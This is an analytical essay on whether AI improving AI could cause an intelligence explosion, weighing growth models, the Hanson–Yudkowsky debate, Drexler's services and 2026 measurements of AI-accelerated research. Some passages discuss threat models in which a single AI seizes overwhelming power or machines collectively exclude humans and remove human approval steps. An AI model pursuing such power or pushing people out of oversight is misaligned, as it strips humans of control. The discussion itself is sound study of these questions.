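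Suppose that 1 per cent better algorithms raise the rate of algorithmic discovery by 1.2 per cent. This is above the threshold of 1, so progress in algorithms accelerates. Suppose also that the benefit to broad capabilities shrinks by 0.3 per cent for every 1 per cent improvement in algorithms, perhaps because the data for broad capabilities are running out. The sum for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below the threshold, so their growth slows. These invented numbers illustrate how an explosion in one kind of ability could leave much of the world nearly unchanged.

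Progress can also stall within the narrow part. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and that the total computing cost is the sum of their separate costs. Overall efficiency A then follows from:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both parts start at 1, each needs one unit of computing power, so the total is two units and A is 0.5. Suppose AI then improves only A₂.

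| A₂ | A | Effect on A of a further 1 per cent in A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 per cent |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 per cent |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 per cent |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 per cent |
| unlimited | 1 | none |

A hundredfold improvement in A₂ cuts the total from 2 units to 1.01, so it doesn't quite double A. The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law, with the unimproved process in place of the human worker. The feedback also weakens, because a given percentage improvement in A₂ then does only about a fiftieth as much for the whole system as it did at the start. A growth spurt can end this way, with A₂ still improving rapidly long after the system as a whole has almost stopped.

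Progress stalls only as long as AI can't improve the other part, A₁. If it later raised A₁ a hundredfold too, A would reach 50, 100 times its starting value. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, for example in making a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, as with new model designs. They also think rapid progress in the near term is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones.

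### Becoming better at improving

A system might improve at its tasks for years without becoming any better at improving itself. Liu and colleagues stress this difference, which is easy to miss because both kinds of improvement can raise the system's score. An experimenter could tell them apart by giving an old improver and a new one the same starting system and budget, then comparing which improves that system more.

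*Hyperagents* (2026) reports a test of this kind. Its system first learned ways of improving itself on some tasks, and the researchers then gave it a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. It improved faster and reached a higher score than when it started from the initial agent. The best agents scored 0.64 after 200 rounds, with a margin of error from 0.55 to 0.72. In a further test, the system raised the accuracy of an existing grading program from 56 to 60 per cent. Some of what it had learned about improvement therefore carried over to a new field. Good's argument requires this kind of compounding, but the gains were modest and came from one system over a limited number of rounds. According to the paper, gains also get harder as scores approach the maximum.

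Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a stricter requirement. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. A machine that reproduces itself needs a description of itself to work from, and they argue that an AI system similarly needs introspection, which they define as the ability to simulate its own workings and make targeted changes to them. They prove that programs with full access to their own code can exist. They think today's language models have only "quasi-introspection", because these models can report on some of what they do but can't inspect and rewrite all of it.

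As evidence of a barrier, Zhang and colleagues point out that models which revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, and sometimes get worse. Repeatedly training models on the output of earlier models can also reduce the variety of what they produce, which researchers call model collapse. Both problems are real, but neither is clearly due to a lack of introspection. A lack of outside feedback explains the first at least as well, and Zhang and colleagues describe the second as a separate obstacle that would affect even a system with perfect knowledge of itself.

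The requirement also seems stronger than Good's loop needs. Human engineers build better models every year without understanding what the numbers inside them do. An AI could work the same way, by reading the training code, changing it and testing the new model. It would be building a successor rather than editing itself, so it would need no more introspection than a human engineer does. Zhang and colleagues prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement, but this is not a great obstacle either, because human engineers and the self-improving agents of 2026 both rely on tests that are usually right.

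### From mathematics to research judgement

Results in mathematics are the best evidence that AI need not level off near the human level. As Patel pointed out, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Nobody had solved it before, so the AI could not have learned the solution from a person. A system with a checkable goal can therefore surpass the people it learned from. Results in Go had already suggested this, but mathematics is much more open-ended.

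AI has also improved some of the methods it depends on. Ord mentions a 2016 system that found better ways of training neural networks, and one from 2022 that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of neural networks' computing power. Both changed the design itself rather than the scaffold around it. The multiplication method is also easy to check, because anyone can confirm that it gives the right product and count the steps. But faster multiplication doesn't change what the network learns, and as in the growth-spurt example, it speeds up only its own share of the total work.

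Much of AI research resembles these problems. A computer can measure whether a program runs faster or whether a model predicts text better. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people at such optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. Yet the same models often fail at complex debugging, where it is usually easy to check whether the fault has gone. Easy checking evidently isn't enough, because the system also has to find the answer, and a pass-or-fail test gives it few clues when a fault could be anywhere.

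Choosing what to work on is even harder. A company can check whether a research direction worked, but this may take a year and a great deal of computing power, and it produces only one data point. In Epoch AI's tests, the models were weak at this kind of judgement. Models may learn some of it by practising on a million quick problems, but the experiments on small models give little reason to rely on that.

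Narrow progress could still remove the obstacle indirectly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system optimizing only for benchmark scores might find, by chance, an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. Such an algorithm would need far less feedback, so a year's worth of slow and ambiguous results might be enough. Human researchers acquire their judgement from about that much evidence, so some learning method can do it, but nobody knows whether a search for better benchmark scores would find one.

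## One self-improving system or a whole economy that improves itself

Good wrote about a single ultraintelligent machine, and many later writers imagined a system that improves itself in private until nobody can compete with it. But AI comes from many companies, tools, models and people that constantly use one another's work. If improvement depends on all of them, no single system can get far ahead of the rest.

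Yudkowsky thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that a single AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent.

### Hanson's imaginary tool company

Hanson opened their debate in 2008 with UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools are good at improving each other. The company keeps the improvements to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

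The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen much of modern computing and had a skilled team, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights aren't enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

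He explained the mechanism more fully in a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, after reading Bostrom's book. A team that improves a piece of software usually sells access to it. The sales pay for its next project, and other teams build on the improvement. A project that isolates itself loses this income while the rest of the world keeps innovating. If better software makes it easier to write more software, that helps outsiders nearly as much as insiders. Hanson compared the lone project to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who forges "industry" by himself.

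The argument works well against a small project that cuts itself off completely. But a project can keep its own discoveries secret and still learn from everyone else's papers. The leading AI companies are also large, and they can earn money without revealing their methods, because customers who rent a model over the internet see its answers but not the numbers inside it.

Hanson expects AI to advance in many modest steps and competitors to stay close together. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he bases this partly on research showing that most innovation consists of "lots of little things". In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he adds that few technologies advance in very large jumps, few improve abilities broadly, and few powerful ones are kept secret for long by a single project. If each of these happened independently one time in ten, all three would happen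 together one time in a thousand. They probably aren't independent, because a company with an unusually large and broad advance has an unusually good reason to keep it secret.

Hanson's argument leaves open how fast the whole economy might grow, and he thinks growth could speed up greatly. He counts three past events that greatly raised growth rates: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains spread more equally each time, which he attributes to better ways of sharing innovations. He admits that three cases make a weak pattern, but he thinks they are a reason to watch for another such event within a century. It could make the world economy grow a hundred or a thousand times as fast. The economy now doubles about every 15 years, so it would then double about every eight weeks, or every five or six days at the higher rate.

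### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that AI can speed up AI research without any single system improving itself. This research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as developing training algorithms, creating benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate each of these, and the research speeds up as it does. None of the tasks requires a system that can do everything or that rewrites itself.

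Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. One service translates documents, another designs aircraft parts, and others develop new services when people ask for them. A translation service might draw on more knowledge of history and chemistry than any person has, but only to translate. It doesn't need to keep learning while it works, so its developers can test a fixed version before they release it. Drexler thinks a self-transforming agent would be harder to build than these services and would offer little extra value.

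Drexler disputes the image of a runaway machine, but he fully accepts the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. He expects AI development to reach a pace with "no obvious limits". He complains that some people, such as Chollet and Kelly, have become complacent because they assume an explosion can't happen until there is a self-improving agent.

Drexler was right about how the loop would begin, since companies are automating AI research task by task and the models they release don't rewrite themselves. His predictions about the products were less accurate. Developers found that one general model could do thousands of different tasks, so they didn't need a separate system for each. They also sell these models as agents, because customers who want a whole job done would rather not manage twenty services. A later update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, extends the services model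 to large language models and still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

The model leaves open who would control the services. Drexler grants that they could help people with bad intentions and make dangerous agents easier to build. A service that can develop any other service can also develop an agent with broad goals of its own, if someone asks for one.

### When programming stops being the bottleneck

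In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding extends the argument from AI companies to the whole economy. He doubts that human programmers are the main obstacle to better machines. Even if they were, he argues, suddenly having a million times as many agents writing software would soon make hardware and energy the bottlenecks. Getting more of both would take more mines, factories and power stations, and building those is work the whole economy already does. So he thinks asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking "can the economy explode?"

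He is sceptical that it can. Most machines and power plants already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the efficiency that physics allows. A machine at 15 per cent can double its efficiency at most twice, and one at 40 per cent only once. Computing power has also grown exponentially for decades, while economic growth has stayed fairly steady or declined slightly.

These limits apply much more to engines than to AI algorithms, whose efficiency has already doubled many times. If software progress continues on existing chips, AI systems could become far better than people at science or hacking while power stations stay much as they are. Vinding's argument is therefore stronger against an explosion in material production than against one in machine ability.

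His view predicts that AI will advance quickly while the wider economy responds slowly, and this is roughly what has happened so far. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, describes research by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada, who find that the "AI economy" in the United States is growing by 2,000 per cent a year but is hard to see in national output. Both can be true while the sector is small. Growth of 2,000 per cent multiplies a sector's size by 21, so one that began at 0.01 per cent of output would reach 0.2 per cent after one year and 4 per cent after two. After three it would be nearly as large as today's whole economy. Within a few years, then, either the sector's growth will slow sharply or the sector will be easy to see in national output.

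Economists disagree about which is more likely. Charles Jones, whose equation is the basis of the standard model, expects AI to have a modest effect on total growth for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* finds that growth could still become explosive, despite possible bottlenecks, if AI took over new tasks fast enough. If the feedback were only just strong enough to make growth explosive, the change might take many decades.

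### An explosion with people in it

James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who all work with a research team at Google, think the usual picture of a single self-improving mind is almost certainly wrong. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* argues that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of thinking together rather than from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Like Hanson, the three say language let knowledge build up, and they add that writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions handle problems that no member fully understood.

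They see the same thing inside today's models. In a study with other researchers, they found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate a debate in which different points of view question and correct one another, and that the models' improvement doesn't come simply from thinking for longer. When the researchers encouraged this debate, accuracy on hard problems rose. Models trained only to give correct answers also became more conversational.

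An agent can now also copy itself, give each copy part of a problem, and combine the results. A copy that gets stuck can make copies of its own. Evans and his co-authors expect the next intelligence explosion to grow like a city, out of eight billion people and eventually trillions of agents. They therefore want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. For example, one government AI might check a company's hiring system for bias, while a second government AI checks the first.

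The evidence about debate does little to support the part of the argument that includes people, because the debate inside DeepSeek-R1 has no human participants. If good reasoning requires several points of view, and one model can supply them all, people become less necessary. The history can also be used to support either side. In the paper's own example, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy. The scribe was part of a more intelligent whole but was also, in a sense, left behind by it.

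There is also little evidence yet of what a large society of agents can do. The paper offers Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, as an early glimpse. But *Autoreflection* (2026), which studies what agents write online, calls Moltbook "a uniquely messy corpus" and notes that some participants in another discussion between agents may have been people pretending to be agents. Even billions of agents aren't a society if they work separately. A better test would give teams of ten, a hundred and a thousand agents the same hard research problem and the same total computing power.

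### How long a lead lasts

If discoveries spread as easily as Hanson thinks, then open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, should stay close behind the best models that companies keep on their own servers. So far they have. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months on its general index in early 2026, slightly more than the three months of Epoch AI's earlier estimate. On 3 December, the best open model was 93 days behind and the best American one 177 days behind, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

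The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's researchers estimate it at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*) and at about seven months for working out from photographs how to assemble furniture (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). A British government institute estimated the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that this gap was closing.

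These figures may make the open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months when the test questions are public but eight to ten months when they are private. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

Even a lag of ten months means that no developer has pulled far ahead of the rest, which supports Hanson. But the best open models come from a few large developers such as Z.ai and Amazon. Their success shows that discoveries spread among companies with many chips, but it is weaker evidence that discoveries spread through the whole economy.

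The comparisons also start from the day a company releases a model, but a company can keep its best model private. If it uses a model privately for three months before releasing it, a rival four months behind in public is seven months behind. Outsiders rarely know how long these private leads are. A company could even sell its previous model to pay for its research while using its newest one to do the research, and so largely avoid Hanson's choice between secrecy and income.

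How much a lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open models are 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. The table shows how far ahead the same 4.4-month lead would put them if progress were faster.

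| Time horizon doubles every | Leader's advantage with a 4.4-month lead |
|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.7 times |
| 3 months | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 21 times |
| half a month | about 450 times |

If a follower goes through the same acceleration 4.4 months after the leader, it stays 4.4 months behind, and the gap in ability is widest when progress is fastest. So the short lags of 2026 are only mildly reassuring about an explosion. The lag might shrink, since followers can learn from what the leader releases. By Mozilla's figures, open models' time horizons have been doubling every 3.9 months, faster than closed models', and would catch up in about 11 months if both trends continued. But the lag could also grow if the leader stopped releasing anything.

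Yudkowsky made the same point with a more extreme example. Suppose that several groups run digital researchers who think 10,000 times as fast as people, and one group makes its researchers 50 per cent faster fifty minutes before anyone else does. Fifty minutes is nearly a year to these researchers, so the group gains almost half a year of extra work. It may find the next improvement in that time and extend its lead. He contrasted this with the computer industry of 2008, where a 50 per cent gain in a laboratory was routine news because a company still had to build a factory to use it. AI companies can use better software almost at once, so in this respect they are closer to his example.

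Hanson listed leaks, shared standards and firms' need for one another's products among the conditions that keep any competitor from pulling far ahead. AI companies still buy chips and electricity from other firms, which profit from any leader's success and can also sell to its rivals. A software lead would end this dependence only if it lasted long enough for the leader to take control of its suppliers or do without them.

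### Many copies under one owner

The difference between one system and many also becomes less clear when the many are copies. A company that hires 10,000 researchers has to train each of them, and they may disagree, compete for promotion or leave for a rival. Ten thousand copies of one model start with the same knowledge. Drexler notes that AI systems can also learn from the combined experience of all the copies and download new knowledge instead of studying it. Such a workforce could be as large as a national economy's and still follow one company's plan.

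This weakens Hanson's argument more than the existence of secret models does. He asked how one small project could make the thousands of separate improvements that a broad advance requires. A project with a million copies of a capable researcher has the research labor of a very large one, even if it employs only a few hundred people.

But copies tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may approve an error that one outsider would catch. Evans and his co-authors emphasise distinct points of view for this reason. A company can vary its copies' instructions or use several different models, but the more they differ, the less it can rely on them to agree. Markets test ideas from people who have little in common, and no company has yet shown that copies of its own model can replace that process.

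### Whether the network would keep its slow members

In a network of people and machines, each company can decide separately how much it still needs people. A company that removes a slow human approval step gets ahead of competitors that keep theirs. Companies can therefore push people out of the system even if none of them wants that result.

Yudkowsky thought the machines might also exclude people deliberately. AI systems could trade improvements with each other, but people couldn't install those improvements in their own brains. Even if no single AI pulled ahead of the others, they could all pull ahead of humanity together, and he thought they could easily agree to exclude "statue-slow, defenseless" people. Hanson answered that the machines would need institutions such as property rights to coordinate and keep the peace among themselves, so they would avoid any attack on people that might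 undermine those institutions.

Hanson has a point about a sudden attack, because a group that takes everything from one class of owners gives other owners reason to worry. But institutions can reliably protect some people while excluding others. English courts enforced property rights for centuries while the law gave husbands control of much of their wives' property. Machines could likewise keep contracts and courts but gradually stop giving people much weight in them.

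An economy could leave people behind even if no single AI pulled far ahead of the rest. Brian Tomasik makes a similar argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014). He is persuaded that an AI seeking power alone would have to outpace the whole world economy, and that it would do better to specialise and sell its services, as ambitious people do. He therefore expects AI to spread through society gradually, but he also thinks people would eventually be unable to keep up and would have to hand control to faster minds.

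A gradual spread would still be better for people than a secret breakthrough in some ways. More people would see it coming, and, as Tomasik says, governments and people outside the AI companies would have more influence over how it went. But competition among machines doesn't by itself keep people in charge. Tomasik's example is the stock market, where many rival firms run trading programs and no program dominates, yet the programs already trade too fast for any person to follow.

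## How much AI is speeding up AI research so far

The feedback loop, whether it runs through one company or a whole economy, accelerates only if improvements in AI speed up AI research by more than the research gets harder. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues quantified this condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if one more point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimated the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point and thought it was rising.

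### Where the 15 per cent comes from

The calculation multiplies three factors, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is more than 1.

| Factor | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | Doublings of algorithmic efficiency for each doubling of research effort | 1 |
| Research gain | Proportional rise in research effort from one more index point | Has to exceed 0.15 |
| Capability gain | Index points from a 2.7-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency | 6.5 |

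Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. The 6.5 comes from the past relationship between models' scores and their training compute, on the assumption that better algorithms help as much as more chips. On these figures, raising a model's score by one point takes algorithms that are roughly 15 per cent better. With r at 1, keeping up the same pace of progress after that takes about 15 per cent more research effort. Progress therefore speeds up only if the improved model increases research effort by more than that.

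They had almost no direct evidence for the research gain, so they made a rough estimate from two of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to 9 per cent a point, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4.

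The fourfold figure is the weakest input because it is the staff's own impression, and people are bad at judging such things. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

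The figure also describes people's productivity, while the threshold applies to all research effort, including experiments. If labour makes up a third of that effort, as the companies' budgets suggest, quadrupling labour raises effort only 1.6-fold. The gain per point then drops from 9 to 3 per cent.

But 9 per cent is also an average over 16 points, and the recent points probably added more than the early ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added 19 per cent, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues similarly observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

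The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate range widely. The table changes only that rate and keeps the other assumptions the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 1 | 15% |
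| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages, newest estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

A gain of 9 per cent would be enough on the newest estimate, but on the lowest the loop would need to be almost five times as strong. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) supports a low figure for small models. Patel and Han combined training methods and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, a combined gain of a little under twofold a year. Their models were tiny by current standards, so the result may not apply to the largest ones.

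Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the research gain from company spending, without asking staff how productive they feel. If a company spends its research money efficiently, the share spent on running AI shows how much AI contributes. They multiply this share by a number for how well a more capable model can replace a larger quantity of AI labour. Older data put that number between 0.15 and 0.3. A company would then have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold.

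No company publishes the share, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. OpenAI's share would still be below half if its experiments cost more than its researchers and their AI combined.

### Tasks of up to 27 hours

METR's time horizon is easier to measure than research productivity. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results on a harder set of tasks, most of them in software. Public models can now complete tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubles about every 110 days, compared with 131 days in the earlier trend from 2023 onwards.

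The doubling time is more reliable than the 27 hours. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as that task's exact length, even though few people may have tried it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in these times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the 27 hours could be as low as 12 or as high as 62. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor changes the horizons but not the doubling time. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had given the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and AI would be improving faster than the trend suggests.

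Models improved less on tasks whose answers could not be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it gave models its own work to do.

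The growth in METR's time horizon shows that AI can do more of the work AI research requires, which is one link in the feedback loop. It doesn't show why the models improved. More chips, more staff and more training on checkable tasks could explain the whole trend, even if AI had contributed nothing to the research. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of ability had accelerated, and that these three mostly cover programming and mathematics, which companies had targeted.

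### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures come from agents doing real research inside the company. *The jagged frontier* estimates that in October 2026 the agents completed without help 46 per cent of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to customers.

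Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how much agents with these completion rates could speed up research. Suppose that such tasks made up all of a researcher's work and that agents finished their share instantly. Completing 23 per cent of the work would then make research at most 1.3 times as fast, and completing 46 per cent would make it at most 1.9 times as fast. The true gain is probably smaller, because people have to find out which attempts failed and longer tasks are harder for agents.

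Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. If they learned between March and October which tasks suit an agent, the success rate would rise even with the same model. If they started handing over harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement. OpenAI knows which happened, but outsiders can't tell from the two success rates.

These are better evidence of a feedback loop than benchmark scores, because OpenAI uses the agents' work to build its next models. More spending could still explain why the agents improved. And a laboratory whose agents do twice as many tasks may not make twice as many discoveries, particularly if the tasks they do best, such as watching a training run, never limited its progress.

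### A break in the loss curve

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of its own code.

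Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Under the standard scaling laws, progress would have slowed, because each further drop in loss takes a larger increase in computing power than the one before.

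An AI speeding up its own development could produce a pattern like this, but so could a backlog of human work. gw (2026), in the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Outsiders also widely believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years. The company may therefore have fixed its problems, applied everything its researchers had learned, and trained several larger models in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this but considers it the leading explanation.

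If a backlog explains the faster fall in loss, the fall should slow again once OpenAI has used up its two years of ideas and its spare chips. If loss keeps falling at the new rate through 2027 without a matching rise in spending, the backlog can't be the reason. Ten months of data is too little to tell which of the two explanations is right.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise solving problems, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which depends heavily on that stage. The omission can matter a great deal. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

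The trend in OpenAI's loss appears to have broken in 2026, but Epoch's capability index and a similar one from METR show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use a longer answer, so a model can be much better at prediction without gaining as much from extra thinking time. They offer this only as a hypothesis, and until somebody confirms it, the lack of a break in the capability indexes is a reason not to read the sevenfold figure as a sevenfold acceleration of AI.

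A year earlier, El Louadi (2025) had used the loss curve to argue the opposite in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. The paper presented a smooth line from 2012 to 2025 with no sign of acceleration, and concluded that nobody had observed the intelligence explosion Good described. But El Louadi used a scaling law to calculate the loss from the growth in training compute, rather than measuring it. A line calculated this way would be smooth even if the models' actual loss had broken from the trend.

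El Louadi's second chart compares rising research spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Those gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. They had to shrink, because the best models were approaching the test's maximum score of 100.

OpenAI's measurements show a break in the trend, so the claim that progress always follows a smooth line is now out of date. El Louadi's broader view, that companies make progress through human effort and ever more chips, holds up better, and gw explains the break in essentially the same way.

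### A twofold speed-up at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, comes closest to separating the effect of a feedback loop from that of spending, because METR could see how fast the company's computing power and staff had grown. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8.

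Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it, but its reasons are mostly secret. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was able to disclose the removal. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the point that matters most for Good's argument, and METR describes the evidence as open to several interpretations.

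The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests instead that Anthropic's scores sped up because the company adopted a training method that OpenAI was already using. OpenAI's scores also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nobody attributed that change to AI doing research, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks why its one doubling of pace should have a different cause from OpenAI's.

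Nostalgebraist's explanation fits the public data well. At both companies, the scores seem to follow one straight line before the break and a steeper one after it, whereas a self-sustaining loop would make the line keep getting steeper. METR's account is partly compatible with this explanation, since METR also thinks that other factors mattered in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later. Nostalgebraist would find it much harder to explain a second break at either company if no new training method accounted for it.

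#### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If METR is right about the cause, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both better algorithms and growth in training compute. Suppose each used to triple every year, so effective compute grew ninefold. To double that pace, effective compute has to grow 81-fold a year. If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to contribute a factor of 27, which means improving three times as fast as before.

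Researchers also need chips for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, research effort is the square root of their product, so tripling that effort with the same chips takes nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the labour needed further. Cotra estimates a speed-up of about tenfold, with wide uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

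The tenfold figure follows from the assumption that AI caused the acceleration, so it can't be evidence for that assumption. The staff's reports are separate evidence, but they have the same weakness as the earlier fourfold figure.

Even a tenfold speed-up would not show that the loop sustains itself. If the weights are equal, as Cotra assumes, ten times the labour raises research effort 3.2-fold. Spread over the 16 index points that Cunningham and colleagues used, that is a gain of 7.5 per cent per point, half their threshold. The gain per point would exceed the threshold only if most of the increase had come with the last few points, or if the threshold were lower than they thought.

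In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that he now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before, but he has raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion only moderately. He describes a feedback loop with three links: more capable models provide more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces more capable models. The evidence for the first link has become much stronger. On the second link, he argues that a twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strictest claims that scarce chips limit research, though chips could still become a bottleneck a little later.

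He also gives sceptics a reason to be careful. If AI labour did not cause the acceleration, something else made progress easier, such as reinforcement learning. The same research effort then produces more capable models than people had expected, which strengthens the third link. So anyone who accepts that progress sped up without a matching rise in inputs has to think that some part of the loop is stronger than it looked. This is a good argument as long as the new method keeps producing gains. If it produced a one-off gain that is nearly used up, the third link will soon be as weak as it was before.

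### What researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers have quickly gone out of date. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers when unaided machines would outperform people at every task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a combined forecast of an even chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to progress from assistant to independent developer, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. One professor expected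 that people would become the bottleneck and that companies would "try to remove the humans, by all means".

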